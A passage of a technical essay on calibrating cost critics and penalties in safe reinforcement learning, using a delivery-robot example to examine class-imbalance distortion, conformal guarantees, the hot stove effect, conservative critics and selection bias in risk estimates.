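| True risk | Critic's score | Correct penalty (weight 50 × true risk) | Score × weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4% | 80.5% | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 91.7% | 5.00 | 0.92 |

Multiplying all odds by 99 keeps the states in the same order of risk but makes the penalties wrong. With a weight of 50, the robot would subtract 25 for a true risk of 1% and never enter the yard. Lowering the weight to 1 gives the right penalty at 1%. But the penalty at 4% is then only 0.80, less than the 0.96 the robot expects to earn, so it crosses when it should stay out.

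A weight of about 1.48 would restore the break-even risk to 1.96%, but only when a clean trip gains 1. If the robot carries urgent medicine and gains 10, its break-even risk should be about 17%, but with that weight it would cross at any risk up to about 85%. The distortion squeezes high risks together near 100%, and no single weight can undo this.

The repair is to divide the odds by 99, which turns a score p into p/(p + 99(1 − p)). A score of 80.5% becomes 4% again. Liu gives the general formula, in which r is the true share of dangerous cases divided by their share in training, and s is the same ratio for safe cases:

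corrected p = pr/(pr + (1 − p)s)

The formula is exact only if sampling changed the proportions of dangerous and safe records without changing the distribution within each group. A danger buffer full of collisions from an earlier, less skilled policy violates that condition. So does SMOTE, which creates examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. When Liu applied the formula to models trained with SMOTE, the average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from scores to observed rates on held-out data, reduced it to 0.026.

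Liu's other experiments show that an engineer who checks only how well a model ranks cases can easily miss the damage to its calibration. On five public datasets, discarding common cases until the classes were balanced raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186, but the probability of ranking a random rare case above a random common one fell only from 0.850 to 0.839. On the most unbalanced dataset, which had 70 common cases for each rare one, the ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes that jump mostly to the small training sets of about 50 cases, because a control model trained on as few cases did equally badly. But the control's sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of balancing from the effect of having so few cases. The models were also tree ensembles trained on tabular data, not neural critics.

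Medical prediction provides more evidence. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that correcting for class imbalance made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome, without ranking patients any better. The overestimation grew as the outcome became rarer. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

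Some standard corrections don't suit this distortion. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant, so it leaves a score of 50% unchanged. It can still help with ordinary overconfidence. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), it lowered the ECE of a collision predictor from 0.072 to 0.052 in one training run. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, is more flexible, but in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024), Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford warn that it wasn't designed for this purpose. They think it may be suitable if it could have calibrated the same model trained on all the data.

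### A critic trained mostly on danger

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without a failure such as a fall. They store safe and unsafe records in separate buffers and draw 80% of each batch, rather than half, from the unsafe buffer to keep the critic from forgetting failures.

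Ju and colleagues expect this to help maintain calibration and reduce missed dangers, but it probably distorts the critic's probabilities. If unsafe states were 1% of experience, this mixture would multiply their odds by 396, and a perfectly fitted critic would score a true risk of 1% at 80%. The training also multiplies an unsafe state's weight by 0.95 for each step between it and the failure, so a state 20 steps before a fall counts about a third as much as one just before it. This lowers scores by different amounts in different states, and the odds formula can't undo it. The robot then acts on the average of the most pessimistic members of an ensemble of five critics. The paper describes no step that converts the result back to natural frequencies.

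The critic may not need calibrated scores for its main use, shielding. A shield adjusts each action so that predicted safety doesn't drop too fast, and how well this works depends mostly on whether the critic can tell safer actions from more dangerous ones. Uncalibrated scores would cause trouble if someone read them as probabilities or multiplied them by a penalty weight.

Ju and colleagues compared their critic with a fall predictor modelled on an earlier system, SafeFall, by shoving the robot harder than in training.

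| | Ju and colleagues, flat | SafeFall, flat | Ju and colleagues, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes rated safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Warning before failure (steps) | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

The new critic missed fewer dangers and warned earlier, but it raised four to five times as many false alarms. These error rates are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of about 60% for both predictors, since a critic that errs on at most 8% of each kind of episode should be right at least 92% of the time. The early warning still seems useful, because when the critic was used as a shield, it kept the robot going under shoves more often than the SafeFall predictor did, especially on uneven ground.

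The critic's caution also depended on the horizon H, the number of steps it looked ahead. One step was too few, while 50 steps made the critic intervene so much that it lowered rewards and sometimes even success. The best compromise was 25 steps, or half a second. All of these tests were in simulation.

### How many clean trips it takes

A critic's scale is hard to check when harm is rare, because there is very little data to check it against. If the yard's risk per trip were exactly at break-even, 1/51 or about 1.96%, the chance of n clean trips in a row would be (50/51)ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 152. A robot therefore needs 152 clean trips in a row to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below break-even.

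A robot facing a true risk of 1% per trip should be allowed to cross, but it will complete all 152 trips without a collision only 22% of the time (0.99¹⁵²), so it will fail the test 78% of the time. At a true risk of 4%, it would pass about once in 500 attempts. The test is therefore good at keeping robots out of dangerous yards, but it often keeps them out of acceptable ones too.

Allowing some collisions improves the robot's chance of passing, but only slowly as the number of trips grows. A test that permits one collision needs 241 trips, and the robot that collides on 1% of trips passes it 30% of the time. A test that gives that robot an 80% chance of passing needs roughly 1,000 trips. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trips without a collision.

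These numbers apply separately to each group in a reliability diagram. The 10% group in the table above had 5 collisions in 100 trips, half the number predicted. If the true risk were 10%, 100 trips would still produce five or fewer collisions about 6% of the time, so the critic's estimate for that group may be correct.

### Averages that hide local errors

Suppose that half the robot's trips carry no risk of collision, because the yard is closed to traffic, and the other half, during busy hours, carry a 2% risk. A critic that predicts 1% for every trip is calibrated. If the company then sends the robot out only during busy hours, the critic becomes miscalibrated even though neither it nor the yard has changed. Collisions are twice as common as predicted, and the robot loses an average of 0.02 per trip instead of gaining the predicted 0.49.

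The same flaw can cause over-caution. If the two halves carry risks of 0% and 4%, a critic that predicts 2% for every trip is also calibrated. It keeps the robot out of the yard, so the robot misses the half of the trips that would earn 1 each with no danger.

Predictions with a small average error can still be far off in some situations. An average squared error of 0.0004 is consistent with perfect predictions on 99% of trips and predictions that are off by 20 percentage points on the rest. If a robot's new policy sends it mainly into that remaining 1%, the predictions it acts on would be almost useless. *From Outcomes to Steps* generalizes this by bounding how much more common a set of states can become after a particular action. The error there can exceed the average error by that factor.

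Scoring harmful and harmless cases separately is one way to look for such errors. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes work by Wallace and Dahabreh, who found that models can underestimate rare events even when their overall calibration looks good, and proposed computing the Brier score separately for each class. The critic in the first Brier example scores 0.94 on collisions and 0.001 on clean trips, and the collision score shows how little warning it gave. But averaging the two scores and picking the critic with the lowest result is a poor way to choose, because it would favour the kind of inflation that balanced batches produce. This critic averages 0.47, while one that predicted 50% for every trip would average 0.25.

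Disagreement between critics does not reliably indicate local errors either. *BCPPO* (2026) tested whether the spread of an ensemble of cost critics could identify the 10% of predictions with the largest errors. The spread scored 0.520, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with an uncertainty range of 0.455 to 0.589. It did help flag some other cases, such as actions that the researchers had deliberately altered. A designer who adds a multiple of this spread to the penalty may therefore add caution in the wrong places.

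### Calibrating a prediction of long-run cost

A cost critic predicts a total over many future steps, and engineers often have no complete record of that total for the policy they want to use. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check that needs only single steps. Their paper is about predicted reward, but the same rule works for cost. Among all states with the same prediction v, the average of

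immediate cost + γ × prediction for the next state

should equal v. Suppose the states that the critic rates at 0.020 have an average immediate cost of 0.002, and the next states have an average prediction of 0.030. With γ = 0.9 the average target is 0.002 + 0.027 = 0.029, so 0.020 is too low. The repair replaces it with 0.029, does the same for every other group of predictions, and repeats the process because the next-state predictions have now changed as well.

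The method changes only the scale of the original critic's predictions, so it can't separate a quiet yard from a busy one if the critic gave them the same number. For this reason, van der Laan and Kallus call their criterion a minimal requirement. They prove that the remaining error depends on how much information the original predictions contained and on how well the data cover the states the policy will reach. If the data came from a different policy, the method also needs good estimates of how the two policies differ or of what follows each action.

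On a simulated hopping robot, recalibration cut the calibration error by a little over a fifth but hardly changed the error on individual steps. When the environment has changed since training, the paper suggests fitting the new scale on a small batch of current data, which takes less work than retraining the critic.

Discounting also distorts the scale, making a critic that predicts failure too optimistic and one that predicts success too pessimistic. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a critic that predicts the probability of reaching a goal safely. With γ = 0.99, a robot certain to arrive safely after 200 steps gets a value of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. Pan and colleagues compensate by dividing the value by the average discount over successful runs.

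### Conformal guarantees and what they assume

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn past errors into a threshold or range with a guaranteed error rate. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses it to set a failure detector's alarm threshold from only 19 successful runs of each task. The threshold is the highest alarm score reached in any of the 19 runs. If the next successful run is of the same kind, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of setting off a false alarm.

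The argument holds only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It would fail if the next patient or the lighting were systematically different. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of 19 runs, and about 14% of those sets (0.9¹⁹) would give a true rate above 10%.

The guarantee covers only successful runs. A detector with random scores would meet it equally well and would catch about 5% of failures. Experiments are needed to measure how many failures a detector catches, and the conformal threshold does not make the scores any better at distinguishing failures from successes.

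Other methods relax the assumption about future data, but they need some substitute for it. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a version that widens the predicted ranges to allow for moderate change. It remains valid only if future conditions stay within a chosen distance of the calibration data. *C-GRPO* (2026) calculates how much protection is lost when a threshold stays the same but conditions change. With n calibration examples and a permitted error rate of δ, the guaranteed coverage is at least

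1 − δ − ε − 1/(n + 1)

where ε measures the change as total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the old and new conditions give to any event. In tests on language models calibrated on school mathematics, actual coverage stayed above this bound even on much harder science questions. For rare harm, however, the bound gives little comfort. A distance of 0.02 is enough to raise a collision risk from 0 to 2%, which is already past the robot's break-even risk.

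*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) uses conformal methods to put an upper bound on the calibration error of predictors that estimate, from camera images, the chance that a simulated system such as a racing car will stay safe. Recalibration consistently lowered the predictors' ECE, and the bounds on the remaining error held in more than 95% of cases, as intended. Such a bound is more relevant to a penalty than a false-alarm rate is, but it again becomes less reliable the more the images the car encounters in use differ from the test images.

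In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make the calibration data more like the conditions a robot would later face. Their detector estimates whether a robot's attempt at a task will fail, using the internal state of a control model that follows written instructions. They added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. On a real robot arm running the control model π0, this raised the F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54. A detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. With a second control model, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. The added runs provide no formal guarantee for kinds of change they don't include.

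An agent can also cause the change itself, because a new penalty changes its behaviour and therefore the data it collects. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) addresses this for medical treatment. Its guarantee for predicted outcomes under standard care holds without reweighting if the calibration data came from patients who received standard care. If they came from patients treated differently, each record must be weighted by how much more or less likely it would have been under standard care. The delivery robot could reweight its records in the same way after its policy changes, but if it has always avoided the yard, it has no records from there to reweight.

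## Why excessive caution persists

A robot that gives up on the yard also stops collecting the records that could prove it wrong. Mark Twain described a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named a bias in learning after this cat, the hot stove effect. The argument runs as follows:

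1. An agent's early results are a small sample, so they can make an action look better or worse than it is.
2. The agent repeats actions that have gone well and avoids actions that have gone badly.
3. It learns about an action only by taking it.
4. If the early results were too good, the agent keeps taking the action and its estimate falls towards the truth. If they were too bad, it stops, and the estimate stays where it was.
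5. Across many agents, pessimistic errors therefore outlast optimistic ones.

### One bad start

Suppose the robot has no cost critic. It averages the results of its trips through the yard and keeps crossing until the average falls below zero. At the true risk of 1%, a trip is worth 0.49, so the robot should never stop crossing.

If the first collision comes on trip n, the robot has earned n − 1 and lost 50. Its total, and therefore its average, is negative if n is 50 or less, so any collision in the first 50 trips makes it give up for good. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. A robot whose first collision comes later keeps going, but a second one soon afterwards can still push its average below zero. With no limit on the number of trips, about half of all robots eventually give up.

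A robot that collides on its twentieth trip has an average reward of (19 − 50)/20 = −1.55 per trip and an observed collision rate of one in 20, or 5%. Both figures accurately summarize its experience. If it had planned 10,000 trips, it now forgoes about 4,900 in reward on average.

An underestimate of risk doesn't last. In a yard with a true risk of 4%, a robot has a 29% chance of completing its first 30 trips without a collision. It then estimates the risk at zero, but it keeps crossing, and its next collision comes after another 25 trips on average. After a few more collisions, it has a reasonable estimate and stops crossing the yard.

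Denrell and March conclude that learning is biased against both risky and novel options. People and firms may therefore look averse to risk or change without having any such preference. The website *Hot Stove Effect* lists evidence from outside the laboratory. Managers who had worked at firms that went through bankruptcy or other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This fits the theory, but the managers may also have learned something true about debt. The site also cites work on trust, where the mechanism is easier to see because people who wrongly distrust others avoid them, so they never find out they were wrong.

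### Learners that cut back without stopping

Earlier models of the effect assumed that a bad start could make a learner drop an option altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the effect occurs even if the learner only tries the option less often. In his example, an option's results are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every learner tries it twice. Those with a positive average try it ten more times, and those with a negative average try it once more. The mean of the learners' final averages is −0.141, and nearly 59% of learners finish with an average below zero.

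For example, a learner whose first two results average 1 has a total of 2. If it takes ten more results, which add zero on average, its expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner whose first two results average −1 has a total of −2, and if it takes only one more result, its expected final average is −2/3, or about −0.67. Both learners start with errors of the same size, but the second collects much less new data to dilute its error.

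The general result needs only one line. Suppose the learner takes k results, then n more, with n depending on the first average. Let u be the option's true value and w = k/(k + n) the share of the early results in the final average. Then

expected final average = u + Cov(first average, w)

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. A better start leads to more samples and hence a smaller w, so the covariance is negative and the final average is too low. This holds for any distribution of results. Denrell proves the same for a learner that moves its estimate a constant fraction of the way towards each new result, much as a cost critic does. The bias reverses if the learner samples more after a bad start, and it disappears if the learner fixes the sample size in advance.

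Suppose every robot makes 20 trips through the yard. Those with no collision make 200 more, and the rest make 20 more. If the true risk is 1%, the average estimate across the fleet is 1.33%. The 18% of robots with an early collision finish with an average estimate of 3.2%, well above the break-even risk.

Denrell also proves that most learners end up too pessimistic, but this result assumes that good and bad surprises are symmetrical. That assumption fails in the yard, where a trip can turn out slightly better than average or much worse. About 55% of the robots in this fleet finish with an estimate below 1%, so most are slightly too confident even though the fleet's average estimate is too high.

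Better statistics solve only part of the problem. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior belief about how good such options tend to be, and revises it less when it has little data. Denrell proves that the average belief of such learners equals the average of the prior, whatever the sampling rule. If a rational learner expected new data to raise or lower its belief on average, it would already have changed that belief.

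Most Bayesian learners still end up pessimistic when payoffs and the prior are both normal. In a test with the same sampling rule as before, the prior was centred on 0, correctly implying that half of all options are worth less than zero. But 53.4% of learners finished with a negative belief about their option when the noise in the results had the same variance as the prior, and 57.7% did when the noise had five times that variance. The negative beliefs are more common than the positive ones but less extreme, because they rest on fewer samples.

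The bias shrinks as a learner collects more data, but a robot that never goes back to the yard collects no new data there, so its bias stays the same size.

### A pessimistic belief or a bad decision

Lasting avoidance is sometimes correct. Suppose that before its first trip the robot thinks the collision risk is equally likely to be 1% or 4%, and it collides on that trip. A collision is four times as likely if the risk is 4%, so the robot should now be 80% confident that it is. Its mean estimate of the risk is then 3.4%, which makes another crossing worth −0.73 on average.

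If the robot has only 20 trips left, it should stay out of the yard, because it would need about 70 clean crossings in a row to bring its mean risk estimate below the break-even level. One in five robots in this position is avoiding a yard that is worth crossing, even though none of them has made a bad decision. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, makes the related point that even a rational algorithm can show this bias.

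With 10,000 trips left, the robot should decide differently, even with the same belief. Suppose it crosses 200 more times and continues only if it has three collisions or fewer. The trial loses 147 on average, but the robot has an 86% chance of continuing if the risk is 1% and only a 4% chance if the risk is 4%, so the whole plan gains about 355 on average. A robot that considers only the next trip would wrongly stay out, even though its belief is correct. Conversely, a robot that estimates the risk at 8% when it is really 4% has a biased belief but is still right to stay out.

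Limited retrials can also help the simpler robot that averages its results. After a collision on its twentieth trip, its total is −31, so 31 clean trips in a row would bring it back to zero. The chance of 31 clean trips is 73% in a yard with a 1% collision risk per trip and 28% in a yard with a 4% risk. In the riskier yard, 31 crossings lose about 32 on average, which is small compared with the 4,900 that a retrial might recover. Like a first trial, though, a retrial makes sense only where later deliveries can make up for a collision.

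*A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion* shows that a more risk-averse decision maker may be more willing to try a risky option, because what she learns reduces the risk she faces later. Risk aversion is therefore not in itself a reason against retrying a risky action.

Denrell and March find that the bias also weakens when agents learn more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory, but that these agents persist longer with options that really are bad. For example, if the robot judged the yard only once, after 200 trips, it would have a 14% chance of wrongly giving up on it at a true risk of 1%. At a true risk of 4%, it would lose 208 on average before it could leave.

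### Learning from others' trips

Robots could also learn about the yard from each other's trips, but this doesn't help if they pool their records from the first day and all follow the same rule. Ten such robots learn like one robot, only ten times as fast. The chance of giving up on the yard is still about half, and if they give up, all ten do so together. Denrell describes the same problem in online reviews. Buyers avoid products with poor reviews, so these products get few new reviews and their low ratings persist.

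Shared records help when somebody keeps crossing for a reason unrelated to the shared estimate. *Hot Stove Effect* observes that friends and bosses do this for people by drawing them into activities they would otherwise have avoided. The delivery company could assign two robots to make 500 trips each through the yard, whatever happens. At a true risk of 1%, they would have about ten collisions and give the whole fleet a fairly good estimate. At 4%, they would have about forty collisions and lose 1,040. The company has to decide how much harm it will accept to get that estimate, and the people in the yard may reasonably want a say in the decision.

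### How conservative critics add to the problem

The cases so far all started with a bad result, but a conservative critic, which is deliberately trained to overestimate costs, can keep an agent away from an action that has never gone badly. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) describes the version introduced in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2021). Training penalises the critic for predicting low costs for new actions that the policy proposes. The purpose is sensible, since a critic that underestimates an unfamiliar danger may not keep the agent away from it.

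But suppose the robot has never used a side lane where the true risk is 0.1%, and the critic estimates it at 2.5%. The robot stays out, so it never makes the trips without incident that would lower the estimate. An upper bound based on disagreement between critics can also keep the robot out of safe but unfamiliar places, though it has little effect in familiar ones. According to Bethell and colleagues, conservative critics often raise predicted costs across large regions, including those the agent has already learned are safe.

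A second problem affects agents with continuous controls, such as steering and speed, which improve their policies by following the slope of the critic's predictions towards actions with lower predicted cost. Flattening the predictions does more damage than adding the same amount to all of them, which would push more actions over any fixed limit but leave the slopes unchanged. If the true risk is 1% along the wall and 4% in the middle of the yard, but the critic predicts near 30% for both, the robot can't tell which way to steer. Bethell and colleagues add that a high penalty weight makes this worse, because almost every action then looks unsafe and learning stalls.

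### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, is meant to overestimate costs mainly where it lacks data. For each record in a training batch, it computes an uncertainty score u, which measures how sensitive the critic's parameters are to that record. It then multiplies the push towards higher costs by

ln(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

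A record with no uncertainty gets no push. When the uncertainty u is 1, the multiplier is 0.69, or 1.39 if the predicted cost is above average. The stated aim is to raise the predicted costs of untried actions, but the full training formula as printed would lower them, so it probably contains a sign error.

Bethell and colleagues point out that with this weighting alone, the critic could overestimate the cost of poorly explored regions forever. They therefore add a refinement step that works as a kind of simulated experience. It picks the records with the most uncertain cost estimates, finds similar records for which the critic's estimates are more certain, and averages their costs, giving closer neighbours more weight. For example, if two neighbours at distances 1 and 3 have costs of 0 and 1, the new target is 0.25. The critic's estimate then moves towards that target, with a limit on the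 size of each change.

Invented data of this kind don't have to be collected and put nobody at risk, but they are accurate only if similar situations have similar costs. An open manhole between two safe stretches of pavement, for example, would get a low predicted cost. The neighbours' costs also appear to be recorded at a single step, whereas the critic is supposed to predict a total over many steps, so the refinement may make some predictions too low.

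Bethell and colleagues tested the critic on six simulated tasks, with five training runs for each method. In two tasks, a car drives to a goal among nine or twenty hazards. In two others, it must press the right button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons. In the fifth, a robot arm reaches for a point without moving too fast or too jerkily, and in the sixth, a two-legged runner must stay below a speed limit. The first two result columns below give average reward and cost per episode during training, and the last two give the average cost in ten runs after training.

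| Task | Cost budget | Conservative critic, training (reward / cost) | Uncertain Safety Critic, training (reward / cost) | Conservative critic, deployed cost | Uncertain Safety Critic, deployed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, 9 hazards | 1 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| Car to goal, 20 hazards | 5 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 | 27.00 | 20.20 |
| Car to button, easier | 5 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 | 7.90 | 15.90 |
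| Car to button, harder | 5 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 | 14.10 | 13.60 |
| Robot arm | 5 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 | 2.98 | 2.45 |
| Runner | 0.1 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 | 16.00 | 0.20 |

During training, agents using the new critic earned more reward than those using the conservative one on four tasks and had a lower cost on five. The headline claim of about 40% fewer violations matches the comparison, on the two button tasks, with an agent that had no safety mechanism. But compared with the conservative critic, cost fell by only about 4% on the second task and rose by about 8% on the third.

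After training, the new critic exceeded its cost budget on four of the six tasks, and on the second its cost was four times the budget. The results also varied so much between runs (the reported spread on that task was 24.6, larger than the average) that ten runs give little evidence about which method is safer. The three-page abstract that Bethell and colleagues published in the conference proceedings omits these deployment results.

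The evidence that the new critic reduces over-caution is stronger. Agents using it completed every deployment run on both button tasks, while those using the conservative critic completed 70% on the easier task and 80% on the harder one. Agents using an ordinary safety critic incurred no safety cost on either task, but they completed only half of the runs on the easier one and none on the harder one. This complicates the case against conservative critics, because the most cautious agents in these tests used a critic that was not trained to be conservative.

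Bethell and colleagues also compared the critics' maps of predicted cost with the true hazards, on the task with twenty hazards. The conservative critic was the best at separating dangerous areas from safe ones overall, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08 for the new critic. But it was poor at showing where the edges of the hazards lay, which matters most to an agent trying to steer past them. Its error in the slopes of the map was 1.95, against 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 0.10 for the new one. The new critic's uncertainty scores also rose with its actual errors, unlike the ensemble spread that *BCPPO* tested.

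### An agent trained to be afraid

In psychology, fear conditioning means learning to associate a cue with harm. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), an agent learns a fear from examples, without experiencing the harm itself. The agent has to find a goal along a simulated pavement. Some moves end the episode, but the agent gets no signal that anything bad has happened, so ordinary rewards can't teach it to avoid those moves.

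Before training, Sanchez and colleagues gave a memory network 38 short sequences in which an agent approaches the danger and 38 in which it doesn't. The network then compared the agent's last three observations with these examples. If their similarity to the dangerous sequences exceeded a threshold, the agent received a negative reward. With a low threshold, the agent gets this penalty even when its observations only vaguely resemble the dangerous sequences. Raising the threshold limits the penalty to close matches.

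| Agent | Average episode length (maximum 150) | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |

Sanchez and colleagues compare the low-threshold agent to people with generalised anxiety disorder. According to one theory, these people attach fear to irrelevant features of a situation and so feel constantly at risk. The delivery robot would be making a similar mistake if it learned from clips of cart collisions to avoid anything on wheels.

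The comparison is suggestive, but the experiment gives it little support. The longest episodes came with the middle threshold, not the low one. More importantly, every agent earned little or no reward, while an earlier method that started from a known good policy earned 0.77. Since the agent without fear never found the goal either, the results can't show that excessive fear stopped an otherwise capable agent from succeeding.

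The agent that feared single images was punished slightly all the time, so the best way to reduce its total punishment was to end the episode quickly, even by walking into the danger. Its episodes were about half as long as the fearless agent's. A penalty that an agent can't escape by behaving well may therefore make it less safe.

Teaching by example lets an agent learn about a danger without having an accident first, but it also passes on the teacher's mistakes. Sanchez and colleagues set the agent's trust in its teacher to the maximum and leave adjustable trust to future work. An agent that fully trusts a mistaken warning would avoid something harmless, so it would never gain the experience that could correct the warning.

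### Fear that fades

One remedy is to let the penalty weaken as the agent becomes less uncertain. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, model this with two learning systems, based on research into animals and people. The instrumental system learns the value of actions from their consequences, including painful ones. The Pavlovian system learns how much pain to expect in a situation and favours withdrawal automatically. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets how far fear overrides the learned values:

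- score for approaching = (1 − ω) × learned value of approaching
- score for withdrawing = (1 − ω) × learned value of withdrawing + ω × expected pain

The agent usually picks the action with the higher score. For the delivery robot, the learned value is 0.49 for crossing and 0 for turning back, and the expected harm from crossing is 0.01 × 50 = 0.50. With ω = 0.3, crossing scores 0.34 and turning back scores 0.15. With ω = 0.6, the scores are 0.20 and 0.30, so the robot tends to turn back. The switch happens at an ω of about 0.49. The learned value of crossing already includes the harm from collisions, so the fear term counts that harm a second time.

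In the flexible version of the model, ω is proportional to a running average of the size of the agent's prediction errors, up to a maximum of 1, so surprises strengthen fear and predictable results weaken it.

Mahajan and colleagues first tested the model in simulated mazes with painful squares. A constant ω of 0.5 reduced the total pain but slowed the agent down. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures, because it wandered around avoiding pain and took a very long time to find the goal. The agent with a flexible ω was almost as safe as the one with a constant ω of 0.5, and it reached the goal in fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 rather than zero, because one move in ten went astray at random. Mahajan and colleagues tuned the flexible rule separately for each maze, and they claim only that some setting works well.

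Another maze experiment links constant fear to the hot stove effect. The maze had a reward of 0.1 on one side and a reward of 1 on the other, behind a painful stretch that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. As constant fear increased, the agent visited the painful side less, so it learned less about the larger reward there.

They then tested 28 healthy volunteers in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a volunteer either touched a jellyfish or withdrew a hand, and might receive a painful shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the chance of a shock was 50% in the first half whatever the volunteer did. In the second half, the correct response avoided the shock 80% of the time. A model with a flexible ω fitted the volunteers' choices and reaction times better than one with a constant ω.

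This is modest evidence that people adjust their fear in this way. Direct measures of behaviour showed no statistically significant effect, so the result depends on the comparison of models. As Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge, uncertainty always fell between the two halves, so the test can't fully separate a response to uncertainty from fear that fades with time. They suggest that lasting avoidance in anxiety and chronic pain may come from a failure to reduce fear when the world becomes predictable, but they did not test patients.

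The same rule would be difficult to use in the delivery robot. If the robot kept a separate average error for each place, its average for the yard would never change while it stayed away, so its fear would never fade. If it kept a single average for all places, uneventful trips on the long route would reduce its fear of the yard without providing any information about the yard. Even a robot that crossed every day would keep making prediction errors. At a known risk of 1%, its prediction would be off by 0.51 on a clean trip and by 50.49 on a collision, so its average error would stay at about 1 per trip however much it learned. Mahajan and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

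A simpler scheme would let the penalty fade with time. If the robot estimates the risk at 5% and this estimate shrinks by a tenth each week, it falls below the break-even risk in the ninth week and the robot starts crossing the yard again. This helps a robot that had an unlucky collision in a yard where the risk is only 1%, but it also sends a robot back into a yard where the risk really is 5%. Intrinsic fear, the method of Lipton and colleagues, keeps every record of a catastrophe to prevent such returns. A compromise would keep the record of the collision but schedule a few closely watched crossings, and stop the robot again after a set number of collisions.

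## Why penalties end up too small

A robot that takes the route with the lowest predicted risk tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated, even if its errors average zero. When it avoids a route because it has overestimated the risk, the estimate stays too high because the robot stops testing it.

### Picking the lowest estimate

Suppose five routes cross the yard, each with a true collision risk of 2.5%. A trip on any of them loses 0.275 on average, so the robot should stay out. It has made about 430 trips on each route and estimates the risks by counting collisions, which gives errors of about 0.75 percentage points in either direction. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the lowest of the five estimates averages 1.63%. That is below the break-even risk of 1.96%, so the robot calculates an average gain of 0.17 per trip on a route where it will lose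 an average of 0.275.

The five estimates together still average 2.5%. The chosen estimate is too low because the robot chose it for being low, and this underestimate grows with the number of routes.

| Routes, all with a true risk of 2.5% | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that some route looks worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50% | 24% |
| 2 | 2.08% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.63% | 74% |
| 10 | 1.35% | 93% |
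| 25 | 1.03% | over 99% |

The bias depends on the errors differing between routes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same faulty sensor served all five routes, the lowest estimate averages 1.88%. Choosing the lowest estimate also does less damage when one route is clearly safer than the rest. If one of the five had a true risk of 1%, each of the others would have only about an 8% chance of looking safer.

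An estimate from another 430 trips on the chosen route would be 2.5% on average, because those trips weren't used to choose the route. A designer can therefore avoid the bias by using one set of records to choose a route and another to estimate its risk.

### How earlier predictions inherit the error

Temporal-difference learning moves each prediction towards the one made a step later. If the agent assumes that its next action will be the one with the lowest predicted cost, the target is

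c + γ min C(s′, a′)

where the minimum is over the next actions a′. With errors that average zero, the average of this minimum is at or below the true minimum, so the target tends to be too low. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the bias can then build up, because each underestimate becomes the learning target for other predictions.

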